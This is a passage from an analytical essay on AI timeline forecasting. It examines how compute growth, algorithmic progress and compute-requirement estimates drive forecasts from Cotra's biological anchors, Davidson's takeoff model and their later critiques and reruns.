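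| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute now, in FLOP | Wait if training compute grows 5× a year | Wait if it grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3 × 10²⁸ | 6.0 years | 8.5 years |
| 3× | 4 × 10²⁹ | 4.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 10× | 5 × 10³² | 1.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 50× | 8 × 10³⁶ | Already crossed | Already crossed |

Across Ho's interval alone, effective compute ranges from six orders of magnitude below the requirement to more than two above it. Since transformative AI has not arrived, anyone who accepts the fastest rate must conclude that the requirement is higher than Cotra's median ("Ruling out the low and high ends of the range" covers this kind of inference). The waits are probably too short in any case, because Cotra's requirement already allows researchers two to five years to develop the methods of 2020, so adding all six years of progress counts some of it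 twice.

An error in the rate of algorithmic progress makes C and g wrong in the same direction, so the two effects add up. If t years have passed since the base year and σ_a is the uncertainty in the rate, the contribution to the spread is (t + T) × σ_a ÷ g. With Ho's figures and fivefold growth in training compute, that is about 2.3 years. The requirement contributes about 2.7 years if its standard deviation is 4.6 orders of magnitude, as in the earlier approximation to Cotra's distribution. The uncertainty in raw FLOP contributes about two months, and the uncertainty in the past growth of training compute less than two weeks. These figures are rough because the spread is now several times longer than the wait, but the ranking is clear enough. Restating the requirement for today's methods would make C precise again but move the same uncertainty into R.

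Growth in compute and progress in methods may also depend on each other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress comes from innovations that help more at larger scale. Ho cites its comparison of a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, with an LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. On this account, developers got much of the gain just by training larger models.

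A slowdown in compute would then slow algorithmic progress as well. Suppose the distance is 10 orders of magnitude, with training compute contributing 0.7 orders a year and better methods 0.5, so the wait is 8.3 years. If growth in training compute falls to 0.4 orders a year, the wait becomes 11.1 years if methods keep improving at the same rate, and 14.6 years if they slow in proportion. The evidence that methods would slow is thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale of the headline figure, and Ho points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily. But if algorithmic progress does depend on compute growth, even partly, that growth rate deserves more attention than the error formula suggests.

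### The chance in each year

A forecaster can also estimate the probability of the crossing in each year instead of a central date. This is the probability that the requirement, R, lies between effective compute at the start of the year and at the end. If the forecaster spreads their probability for R evenly over the next W orders of magnitude, the yearly chance is g ÷ W.

With W = 12, five years of growth at g = 1 cover 5 of the 12 orders of magnitude, a chance of 42%. At g = 0.25, they cover 1.25 orders, a chance of 10%. With a range this wide, getting today's level of compute wrong by a factor of two changes either figure by at most 2.5 percentage points, but halving the growth rate still halves the chance.

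Carl Shulman's reply to Yudkowsky drew on this reasoning, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, explained it at more length in "I. From GPT-4 to AGI", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner used to think it unreasonable to put so much probability on the present decade. He changed his mind when he decided that he should be uncertain over orders of magnitude of effective compute, not over years. Even at its best, Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, delivered only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade. He expected about 5 in the four years after GPT-4 and more than 10 over the decade.

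He also expected the pace to drop sharply after the early 2030s, because spending could not rise much beyond clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion, chips could only be specialised for AI once, and research teams would run out of talented people to hire. He puts the single most likely year for AGI later this decade, but allows that people can reasonably disagree about the median.

Todd reaches a similar view mainly by looking at chip supply. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, which makes them, so after one more doubling, further growth in AI chip production will depend on building new factories. If chip production then rises 20% a year and chips improve by 30% a year, compute will grow by only about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. Progress that used to take two years might take five to seven if growth in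 the research workforce also slows.

Suppose the compute needed is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 12 orders of magnitude. Todd puts recent growth in effective compute at 12 times a year, or 1.08 orders, which gives a 9% chance of reaching the required amount in any given year. At a third of that pace the chance is 3%, so four fast years add as much probability as the twelve slow years that follow. Todd roughly estimates a 40% chance of transformative effects within the next few years, 30% for a slower route that arrives before 2036, and 30% for everything else, though he warns that these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points.

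In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated the chance of AGI as if he knew only how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956 and that it had not yet succeeded. He treated the effort as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. When each calendar year is a trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. When a trial is instead a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run, a tenfold increase contains about 231 trials, and his central estimate rises to 15%. Averaging over several definitions of a trial gave an overall estimate of 8%.

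Part of the rise to 15% comes from the choice of when to start counting failed trials. Compute increased by nearly 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, and if counting starts in 1956, each of those orders adds failures that lower the chance of success in the next. Davidson gave half the weight to a much later start because he thought early computers were too weak for their failures to be informative.

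His inputs also went out of date quickly. In his conservative case, a developer spends $100 million on the largest training run in 2036, at prices a hundred times lower than in 2020. That buys about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest known run is already close to that, ten years early. The growth in compute alone would have given someone who accepted his framework in 2021 good reason to raise their estimate since then.

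All these arguments depend on how a forecaster spreads probability over the remaining orders of magnitude. The next table compares four choices, assuming that g is 1 for five years and then falls to 0.25. The last row uses Davidson's central assumptions with a 1956 start and treats his measure, raw compute, as if it grew at the same rates.

| Distribution of the requirement | Chance in the five fast years | Chance in the next five years |
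|---|---|---|
| Even over the next 12 orders | 42% | 10% |
| Even over the next 24 orders | 21% | 5% |
| Bell-shaped, 10 ± 4 orders away | 10% | 7% |
| Davidson's trials, counted from 1956 | 10% | 2% |

Doubling the width of an even spread halves both chances, so transformative AI is still four times as likely to arrive in the fast years as in the slow ones. The bell-shaped distribution reduces the usefulness of tracking compute more, because it puts little probability on the nearest orders of magnitude. Fast growth then mostly takes developers through amounts of compute that the forecaster already thought were too small.

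Aschenbrenner's claim about the most likely year still holds in that case. The yearly chance reaches about 4% at the end of the fast period and stays at or below 2.5% afterwards. But the median is 25 years away, so a forecaster told only that the peak falls in this decade would be misled. If the standard deviation were 2 orders of magnitude instead of 4, the peak would also fall in the slow years. A wider range therefore strengthens the case for treating this decade as special, because it leaves more probability on the orders of magnitude that developers are about to cross.

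## Testing how far each input moves the forecast

The waiting-time formula ranks the inputs when growth is constant. Full forecasting models add ceilings on spending and feedback from AI to research, so forecasters have to change an input and rerun the model to see how much it matters. They have done this several times, but Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's model or Davidson's.

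### What a fair test requires

A fair test varies each input over its own plausible range, such as the one with an 80% chance of containing the true value, because forecasters know some inputs far better than others. Raising every input by 10% would ignore that difference. The forecaster sets one input to each end of its range, keeps the others at their central values, and records how far the median date moves. To measure the effect on the spread, they draw all the inputs at random thousands of times, then repeat the draws with one input fixed and see how much the spread of dates shrinks. An input can score high on one measure and low on the other. If its central estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, learning the true value may narrow the forecast a lot without moving the median in any predictable direction.

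Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measured spread in this way for a yes-or-no outcome instead of a date. The outcome was whether AI progress would accelerate by itself, with no extra chips or human researchers. He drew six inputs 200,000 times, and progress accelerated this way in 49% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a fixed task falls, would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%, and the remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency and those five. The model also needs the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete, but learning it exactly would remove almost no variance, because researchers have already measured it fairly well and the condition that depends on it usually holds by a wide margin.

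No published test of Cotra's or Davidson's model works like this. Each one replaces some inputs with somebody else's values, so the result depends on how far two parties disagree as well as on how sensitive the model is. (Kwa's sensitivity analysis, in "Narrowing the range from what AI systems can already do", concerns a different kind of model.)

### Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people whose past predictions on many subjects had been unusually accurate. Three of its questions came close to inputs in Cotra's model: the price of computing, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training image-recognition models. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) put the superforecasters' median answers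 into Cotra's spreadsheet but left the requirement distribution unchanged because the tournament had not asked about it.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Gap by 2050, in orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | 1.5 |
| Doubling time of that spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 2.1 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 0.7 |
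| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.2 |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | Opposite direction |

The last column is calculated from the other two and ignores Cotra's ceilings. It shows why Hadshar found that spending growth was the largest cause of the difference in results.

With Cotra's inputs, the model gives a 46% chance that the required compute is affordable by 2050. With the superforecasters' inputs, it gives 20% and moves the median date from about 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar also ran the model with the superforecasters' most aggressive forecasts, which gave 32%, and their most conservative, which gave 7%. She treats the range from 7% to 32% as a 90% interval, but each end comes from setting all the forecasts to their extremes at once. If the errors are independent, the range is much wider than a true 90% interval,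 and Cotra's 46% still falls outside it.

The two sides reasoned about spending differently. Cotra asked what a company with a real chance of building transformative AI could afford, arrived at $100 billion for a training run in 2040, and worked backwards. Many superforecasters took current costs and applied a modest multiplier, and some argued that training costs had been stuck near $10 million for years. Part of the gap in prices comes from measuring different things, because the tournament asked about the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts large buyers get.

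About 2.2 of the 5.5 orders of magnitude in the table come from the starting values, which are estimates of the level of compute. This is consistent with the finding that the level hardly matters, because these estimates were forecasts made two to five years ahead. Multiplying cost by FLOP per dollar gives about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Cotra's largest run of 2025 and 2 × 10²⁵ for the superforecasters' largest run of 2024. The largest known run, at 5 × 10²⁶, lies between them. Tracking compute has since resolved this disagreement, which was equivalent to several years of waiting.

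Hadshar warns that these inputs matter only for some requirement distributions. If the requirement is low, even the superforecasters' slow growth is compatible with very short timelines. This follows from the waiting-time formula, in which halving growth from 1 order of magnitude a year to 0.5 adds two years to the wait for a requirement two orders away, but twelve years for one twelve orders away. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a companion post, calls the untested requirement distribution "a very important driver of model outputs".

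A second rerun used Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which bases its distribution for the compute requirement on scaling laws instead of biology. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its training compute. With Epoch AI's default inputs, the median date is 2036. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, Hadshar substituted the superforecasters' figures for spending and algorithmic progress. The median moved to 2065, and the chance of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 70% to 38%. Spending growth again made the most difference, but algorithmic progress made almost as much, although it had mattered little in Cotra's model.

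The superforecasters did not believe either result. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Cotra's model gives about 35% with their compute inputs, so those inputs explain only part of their disagreement with Cotra. The rest must come from different views of how much compute transformative AI requires, the stricter definition, or doubts about the whole approach.

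### Davidson's model with newer data

Davidson ran a test of this kind in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He kept Cotra's distribution over the compute required but changed the path of compute, raising the limit on spending and having AI systems speed up research as they improve. He also allowed developers to automate work sooner by running existing models on very large amounts of compute. Together these changes moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

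John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model is harder to interpret because he changed two inputs. He raised growth in effective compute to Epoch AI's figures, and he cut the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* presents the forecast's move from 2043 to 2030 as the effect of correcting the growth rates alone. To get the new requirement, Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP, and applied Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute.

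Crox also reported the effect of each change on its own, which makes his update more useful than readers might expect from the headline. He started from 2040, the date from the interactive version of the model.

| | Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's growth rates | 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

Correcting growth brings the date forward by five or six years, and lowering the requirement brings it forward by eight. Making both changes brings it forward by between eleven and twelve years, less than the sum, because each order of magnitude takes less time when growth is faster. Even then, 3.7 orders of magnitude take about six years in the model, compared with about three and a half if growth stayed constant at Epoch AI's rates. They probably take longer in the model because Davidson caps the share of the world's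 AI compute that can go into training, and faster growth reaches the cap sooner.

Crox's final forecast of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, which gave 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. He varied growth and the compute requirement together across the scenarios, and he assumed that growth would slow from 2025 as training runs became harder to pay for.

The growth figures also differ between the two accounts. Crox puts actual growth at about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model. Alexander puts it at 10.7-fold, compared with a forecast of 3.6-fold that he attributes to both Cotra and Davidson. His review also uses 3.6-fold as Epoch AI's figure for physical compute alone, so one of the two uses may be a mistake. The choice of figures affects how wrong the forecasters appear, because actual growth, measured in orders of magnitude a year, was 1.9 times what they expected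 by Alexander's figures and 2.7 times by Crox's.

### How much of the error was algorithmic progress

Alexander attributes the late date mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, and says that correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. That is doubtful for Cotra's model, because she also capped the total algorithmic progress. For the medium-horizon hypothesis, she assumed that the compute requirement would halve every two years and fall by at most three orders of magnitude over the century. At that rate, it would reach the limit around 2040. If it fell threefold each year instead, it would reach the limit around 2026 and then stop falling. Correcting only the rate would therefore have raised her probabilities for the 2020s and 2030s but left the probability for 2050 almost unchanged.

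The limit also explains why the model's output barely changed when Hadshar slowed the superforecasters' rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.7, a result she reports without explaining. She slowed it to match Cotra's view that progress on narrow tasks is faster than progress towards transformative AI. At either rate, methods would deliver most of the gain the limit allows by about 2050, so the test could hardly have shown that algorithmic progress matters. The limit now looks like the more serious mistake. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, they have already delivered nearly all the progress that the medium-horizon hypothesis allowed before 2100.

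Dropping every anchor except the middle one barely moves the central estimate, because Cotra's weights are nearly symmetrical. But someone who believed in only the short or the long horizon would get a very different date, because Cotra's medians for the two are seven orders of magnitude apart. Covering that gap takes nearly thirteen years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about seven at 10.7-fold. Switching from the slower rate to the faster one shortens the time needed to cover twelve orders by about ten years, so the choice of horizon matters about as much as the choice of growth rate. Alexander, by contrast, suggests that the choice of horizon matters little compared with algorithmic progress.

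### Moving the requirement instead

Kokotajlo ran the opposite test in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. Cotra put about half of her probability on a compute requirement below 10³⁵ FLOP. Kokotajlo estimated that raising this to 80%, while keeping the rest of her model, would move the median forecast from around 2050 to around 2040.

His calculation scales up the lower part of the distribution without changing its shape:

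1. The probability below 10³⁵ FLOP rises from 50% to 80%, so every amount in that region becomes 1.6 times as likely.
2. The point that used to have 30% of the probability below it now has 48%, which makes it almost the new median.
3. In Cotra's spreadsheet, that point corresponds to a date shortly after 2040.

The same scaling raises the probability of reaching the requirement by 2050 from 46% to about 74%, a rise of 28 percentage points. The superforecasters' inputs lower the probability by 26 points.

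Kokotajlo considers ten years conservative, partly because his own figure is 90%, not 80%. The higher figure makes less difference than it seems to, because with 90% below 10³⁵ FLOP the new median is the old 28% point, and even with 100% it is only the old 25% point. His stronger reason is that scaling the distribution leaves much less probability just above 10³⁵ FLOP than just below it. Anyone confident that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough should also think that considerably less would probably be enough, so the distribution's shape has to change as well as its height.

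Davidson's model allows a similar comparison, because Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone can change the model's inputs. The site's aggressive simulation has a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below Davidson's, and a median date for full automation of late 2033 instead of 2043. If nothing else differs between the two runs, lowering the requirement by one order brings the date forward about two years. In Cotra's model, the effect seems to be more than four years per order. Kokotajlo's change also brings the date forward ten years, but it lowers the median requirement by only about 2.2 orders if her distribution is roughly bell-shaped.

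Kokotajlo tried out many of his disagreements with Cotra before writing, and says that this one was the biggest. But he mostly deferred to her on the growth of compute, so growth was unlikely to show up as a major disagreement. Hadshar's reruns have the reverse limitation, since they could not have shown that the requirement mattered more than the inputs they tested. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski pointed out that at the long-run historical pace of about one order of magnitude every six or seven years, a gap of twelve orders takes about 75 years to cross. Kokotajlo replied that he expected something like that historical trend plus a large increase in spending as transformative AI came closer. Two people who agreed about the requirement could therefore still disagree by decades about when transformative AI would arrive, if they expected compute to grow at different rates.

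### The centre and the width

In these cases, changing the growth or path of compute moved the median by five to forty years, and changing the requirement moved it by eight to ten. These ranges don't show that growth is the more important input, because the forty-year shift reflects how far apart Cotra and the superforecasters were in the early 2020s. Measurement has since removed much of that disagreement, at least about the recent past.

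Current ranges give a different ranking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute at about fivefold a year and algorithmic progress at twofold to sixfold. Together, these give 10-fold to 30-fold annual growth in effective compute. At those rates, a requirement ten orders of magnitude away would be reached in 6.8 to 10 years, a difference of a little over three years. At a rate in the middle of that range, raising the requirement from 6 orders of magnitude away to 14 delays the date by about six and a half years. So the requirement now moves the centre of the forecast about twice as far as growth does, as long as the current pace continues. A wider range for algorithmic progress, such as Ho's, would bring the two effects closer together, and an early slowdown in compute growth could reverse the ranking.

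The evidence about width is less direct, because none of these tests shows how much the range of dates would narrow if a forecaster learned one input. Hadshar's results do show that slower growth widens the forecast. With Cotra's inputs, the probability rises from 30% to 46% in less than ten years. With the superforecasters' inputs, it takes twenty years to rise from 20% to 35%, and the probability left over after 2100 is 40% instead of 22%. Both runs use the same uncertainty about the requirement, but slower growth spreads it over more years. Kokotajlo's change affects the width as well as the centre, because it takes probability away from the largest requirements and therefore from the latest dates.

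### Luck or method

Nobody in these comparisons predicted all the growth rates correctly. Alexander credits Cotra with coming close on spending and the price of compute, which she estimated from budgets and long price trends. She was furthest off on algorithmic progress, which she said she had given the least time. She lengthened Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months to between two and three and a half years because she expected slower progress on a transformative task. That adjustment explains about a third of the gap between her rate and threefold progress a year, and the rest was already present in their measurement.

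Alexander thinks Cotra's source measured progress on an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests another explanation, that the models were small. It estimates that a decade of better methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 35% a year, which is close to Cotra's rate. A widely used estimate for language models is a factor of 22,000 over a decade, or 2.7 a year. Cotra could not have known this in 2020, but she could have known that her estimate was fragile. nostalgebraist complained at the time that it rested on one paper about image classifiers. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed correctly that methods would improve faster than she assumed and, like Barnett, objected to her use of single values. A fair test would have exposed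 the problem if it had also varied the limit on total progress.

The superforecasters came closer on algorithmic progress. They forecast that the compute needed to reach a given performance would halve every 1.6 years, while Epoch AI's estimate from historical data, published a few weeks after the tournament closed, was every 0.75 years. They did worse on spending. By 2023, the largest training run had already cost more than they forecast for 2024. Both errors underestimated growth, so they compounded.

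Crox's growth rates came from measurement, but he reached his date of 2030 after lowering the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude because of what AI could already do. Alexander notes that the date matches current expectations. Those same achievements shaped the expectations, so the match is weak evidence that the model is right.

For forecasts of the next few years, extending a measured trend has the better record. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the tournament's early questions and found that individual forecasters, including superforecasters, did no better than a formula that continued the current trend. On four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened.

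However, the trend can't be used to project spending indefinitely. If spending on the largest training run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, a $1 billion run today would be followed by a $1 trillion run in about five and a half years. Growth has to slow at some point, and when it does depends on how much companies and governments are willing to pay. Cotra at least addresses that question by working backwards from budgets, although nobody will be able to check her answer for years.

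## Using a very wide range without narrowing it

The reruns described so far keep Cotra's method and change its inputs. Yudkowsky argues that the method would fail whatever inputs it used. His essay is a series of imagined conversations with forecasters, starting with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and projected when supercomputers would match it. They reached that speed in 2008, only two years earlier than he projected, but human-level AI did not follow.

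### The case for discarding the estimate

Yudkowsky thinks the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed. He compares this to a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the disaster would happen without knowing the current minimum.

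He doesn't think we can use biology to estimate the missing number. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that this comparison is useless because we know how brains and chips use energy. Comparing their computation seems more reasonable, he argues, only because we know less about how a brain or a future AI would use it. He also rejects the evolution anchor because researchers designing programs use computation nothing like the way natural selection did.

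Cotra's model allows for better methods, but Yudkowsky expects developers to switch to different methods rather than run the same ones with less compute. If the compute requirement halves every two to three years, methods became about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute should then have been able to match the AI of 2021, which he finds absurd. Researchers in 2006 had no standard way to turn much more compute into better results. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because training one much larger network would not have helped.

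He also distrusts the median of 2050 because it was published in 2020, which fits a joke attributed to Charles Platt that forecasters always put AI thirty years away. This is his weakest evidence. When Barnett fitted a trend to past forecasts, the trend gave more than thirty years, and when Barnett dropped every forecast later than 2100, the median was 25 years.

On this view, a wide range doesn't make the calculation safer, because combining irrelevant estimates produces another irrelevant estimate, however wide their error bars. The long list of caveats may even make readers trust the result more. Yudkowsky thinks Cotra's uncertainty should have led her to "throw out this whole deal and start over". He recommends planning as if there will be no more than two years' warning.

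### Bounds instead of a date

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), accepts much of this. He doesn't expect anyone to build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error. He thinks it more likely that narrow systems will be useful, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work. He notes that climate models try to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Cotra's model omits factors that will almost certainly matter. He therefore uses Cotra's model to judge which dates would be surprising.

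| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he would find defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

The figure for 2060 rests on Cotra's projection that developers will be able to afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain by then, even on tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt once. They will also have had forty years to find better methods and collect data. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if that were not enough to produce transformative AI. Mild surprise usually means a probability of 60% to 65% for him, but he lowers it to 50% here because he thinks the burden of proof is on those making the claim.

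By 2100, on the same projections, a developer could afford even the compute that the evolution anchor requires. The eighty years until then are also longer than programmable computers had existed when he wrote. In some of Cotra's scenarios, enough compute is affordable by 2036, and profitable AI could attract investment that speeds up progress. But several uncertain things would have to go right for transformative AI to arrive by then. If training needs long horizons, the compute will probably be unaffordable, and fifteen years may be too short to assemble the data.

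These bounds depend on more than the width of the range. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's alternative estimates of the chance of transformative AI by 2036, which are 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on aggressive ones. Karnofsky's minimum of 10% is five times her conservative figure, so it depends on his judgement that the conservative assumptions are too pessimistic. His minimum of one third by 2100 is better supported, because her estimates for that year run from 60% to 90%.

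Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), quoting Cotra's case for the soft upper bound, which is that somebody will probably take the first affordable route or a cheaper one. Cotra also expected her model to overstate the chances of transformative AI in the very near term, when data or regulation might hold developers back, and to understate them by about 2075, when researchers would probably have found a different route.

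He also considers the 20 watts. He would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if AI had shown insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like power, and if there were no better measure. He thinks computation meets conditions like these. The forecast in a parody from Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) does not. In the parody, a Victorian scientist reasons that because the Moon travels through space, a spaceship must be as big as the Moon. He predicts the first spaceship for 2052, based on ships doubling in length every 18 years and a figure for the Moon's size that is about ten times too small. But longer ships had never got any closer to space, while larger training runs had repeatedly produced better AI.

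### The bounds in late 2026

The lower limits have held up better than the upper ones. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that by early 2026 most of the discussion was about dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates came mainly from people who expected current methods to fail. A 10% chance by 2036 now looks very cautious. Todd's rough estimates, described earlier, add up to about 70% by that year, above the 50% that Karnofsky considered the highest defensible figure. They therefore imply at least 70% by 2060, close to his upper limit for that date.

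This is roughly what we should expect, because the compute argument supports only the lower limits. It gives a soft upper bound on the date, which can't show that an earlier date is unlikely. Karnofsky capped the 2060 figure at 75% mainly because transformative AI did not feel close in 2021.

Yudkowsky's main objection to the bound was that the method might not work at any scale. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, enlarged to the size of a brain and trained with existing techniques, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Nobody has run that experiment, and developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning. But Karnofsky's argument required only that a fairly similar design keep improving with more compute, and such designs have. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no change of method as large as Yudkowsky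 anticipated had occurred.

Yudkowsky was nevertheless right that 2050 was too late. He expected either that deep learning would succeed quickly or that researchers would find something better before the 2050s. So far, the first seems to be happening.

### What the bounds depend on

A bound of this kind requires compute to cover most of the range by a given date, and whether it does again depends more on how fast compute grows than on its present level. The next table roughly estimates when developers will reach Cotra's long-horizon median of 10³⁸ FLOP, starting from a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026. Methods improve threefold a year from 2020, but in the last column they stop improving after four orders of magnitude, the limit Cotra set for this hypothesis.

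| Growth in training compute per year | Methods keep improving | Methods stop at Cotra's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2034 | 2037 |
| 2.5× | 2036 | 2045 |
| 1.5× | 2039 | 2068 |

Five of the six dates are before 2060, and most of those are 2040 or earlier. The exception combines Cotra's limit on methods with growth of 1.5 times a year, roughly the slower rate that Todd expects later. If the estimate of today's level were wrong by a factor of three, that date would move by less than three years and the others by five to about 14 months. Changing the growth rate moves the date in the last column by 31 years.

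An early date in the table doesn't make Karnofsky's whole argument apply earlier, though, because he relied on forty years of work on data and methods as well as on abundant compute. If compute reaches the same point in 2036, researchers will have had only about fifteen of those years, but with far more money and staff than he could have counted on in 2021.

The bound also fails if the range is in the wrong place. Many people could reasonably have taken Moravec's estimate as a soft upper bound, expecting engineers to work out the rest once computers matched the brain. Computers passed his figure 18 years ago. Moravec had left out the computation needed for training, which hardly featured in the AI of his time. Cotra's central estimate for training is more than ten orders of magnitude above the computation a brain does in a second, but she could also have missed something. Karnofsky replies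 that Moravec still did well for someone forecasting decades ahead, especially compared with the common view that AI was a long way off. That is a fair defence of Moravec's forecast as a rough date, but it doesn't make his estimate a reliable upper bound.

The evolution anchor is meant to guard against such surprises by setting a very high requirement. Karnofsky says that even this anchor implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. But the anchor omits the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, so *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues against treating it as an upper bound. Lin objects in *Biological anchors external review* that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that is practical to search and contains one capable of reaching AGI. If researchers can't do that, matching evolution's computation won't be enough.

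Cotra reserves a 10% probability for higher compute requirements. A forecaster who raised that to 40%, and saw no other route to transformative AI this century, could give it at most a 60% chance of arriving by 2100, which is below Karnofsky's estimate of two thirds.

The bottleneck may also be data and practice environments rather than compute. In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, one reader argued that developers of language models had been lucky because people had already written the training data, and that transformative tasks might need data and environments that nobody knows how to make. Another reader answered that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend $1 billion employing 2,000 people for five years to build them. The first reader thought this worked mainly for data already known to be easy to produce. Developers have since begun using compute for reinforcement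 learning on tasks where they can check the answers, but it is less clear how well this will work on long-horizon tasks.

### How much is just Moore's law

nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model is mostly a wrapper around the assumption that hardware will keep improving. If it does, developers will eventually have enough compute for almost anything, even re-running evolution. Cotra's full hardware assumptions give a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100. About three orders of magnitude of hardware improvement would give 52%, and none at all would give 34%.

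Alexander responds in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth. If hardware keeps improving, he argues, the model is still useful for calculating when enough compute will be available. He adds that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the assumption of continued hardware progress will not have mattered much.

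The comparison with a meteor is too generous, because hardware accounts for 44 percentage points of the forecast for 2100 and there are good reasons to think hardware progress will slow. But the objection is also overstated, because even without any hardware improvement the model gives a probability slightly above the one third that Karnofsky would accept as a minimum. Hardware also matters less over the next few years. According to Epoch AI's figures, better chip performance per dollar accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

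### Uncertainty in both directions

People often treat doubts about a forecast as a reason to expect a later date. Yudkowsky has a character called Humbali argue this. Humbali says that someone who expects AGI soon concentrates more probability in each year than someone with a wide distribution centred on 2050. He concludes that anyone who expects AGI soon but might be wrong should spread their probability over more years, which moves their median later.

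Yudkowsky replies with a distribution whose median is 50,000 years away. It is far wider than Cotra's, so it should count as humbler by Humbali's standard. But it implies a roughly 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident. A distribution can be spread over a wide range of years and still imply very high confidence about the coming decades.

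Widening a range equally in both directions does not move its centre. Suppose the median requirement is 10 orders of magnitude above current compute, and compute grows by one order a year, so the median wait is 10 years. If the standard deviation of the requirement doubles from two orders to four, the chance of waiting less than five years rises from under 1% to about 10%, and so does the chance of waiting more than 15 years. If growth later slows, the late dates spread out further, but the median wait still depends only on the median requirement and the path of compute.

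Alexander calls one version of the mistake the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy." He says critics of Cotra's model noticed that it might be wrong and kept assuming that nothing unusual would happen, even though some of the possible errors implied that AI would arrive sooner.

Uncertainty is also a poor argument for early dates. In Yudkowsky's essay, a character representing Open Philanthropy objects to his position by arguing that if nobody knows whether Cotra's route would work, her date can't be a soft upper bound, but it isn't predictably too late either. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection is partly fair. He revises his claim to say that the biological estimate provides very little information about the date, and that he separately thinks the estimate is too late because of his own model of AI progress.

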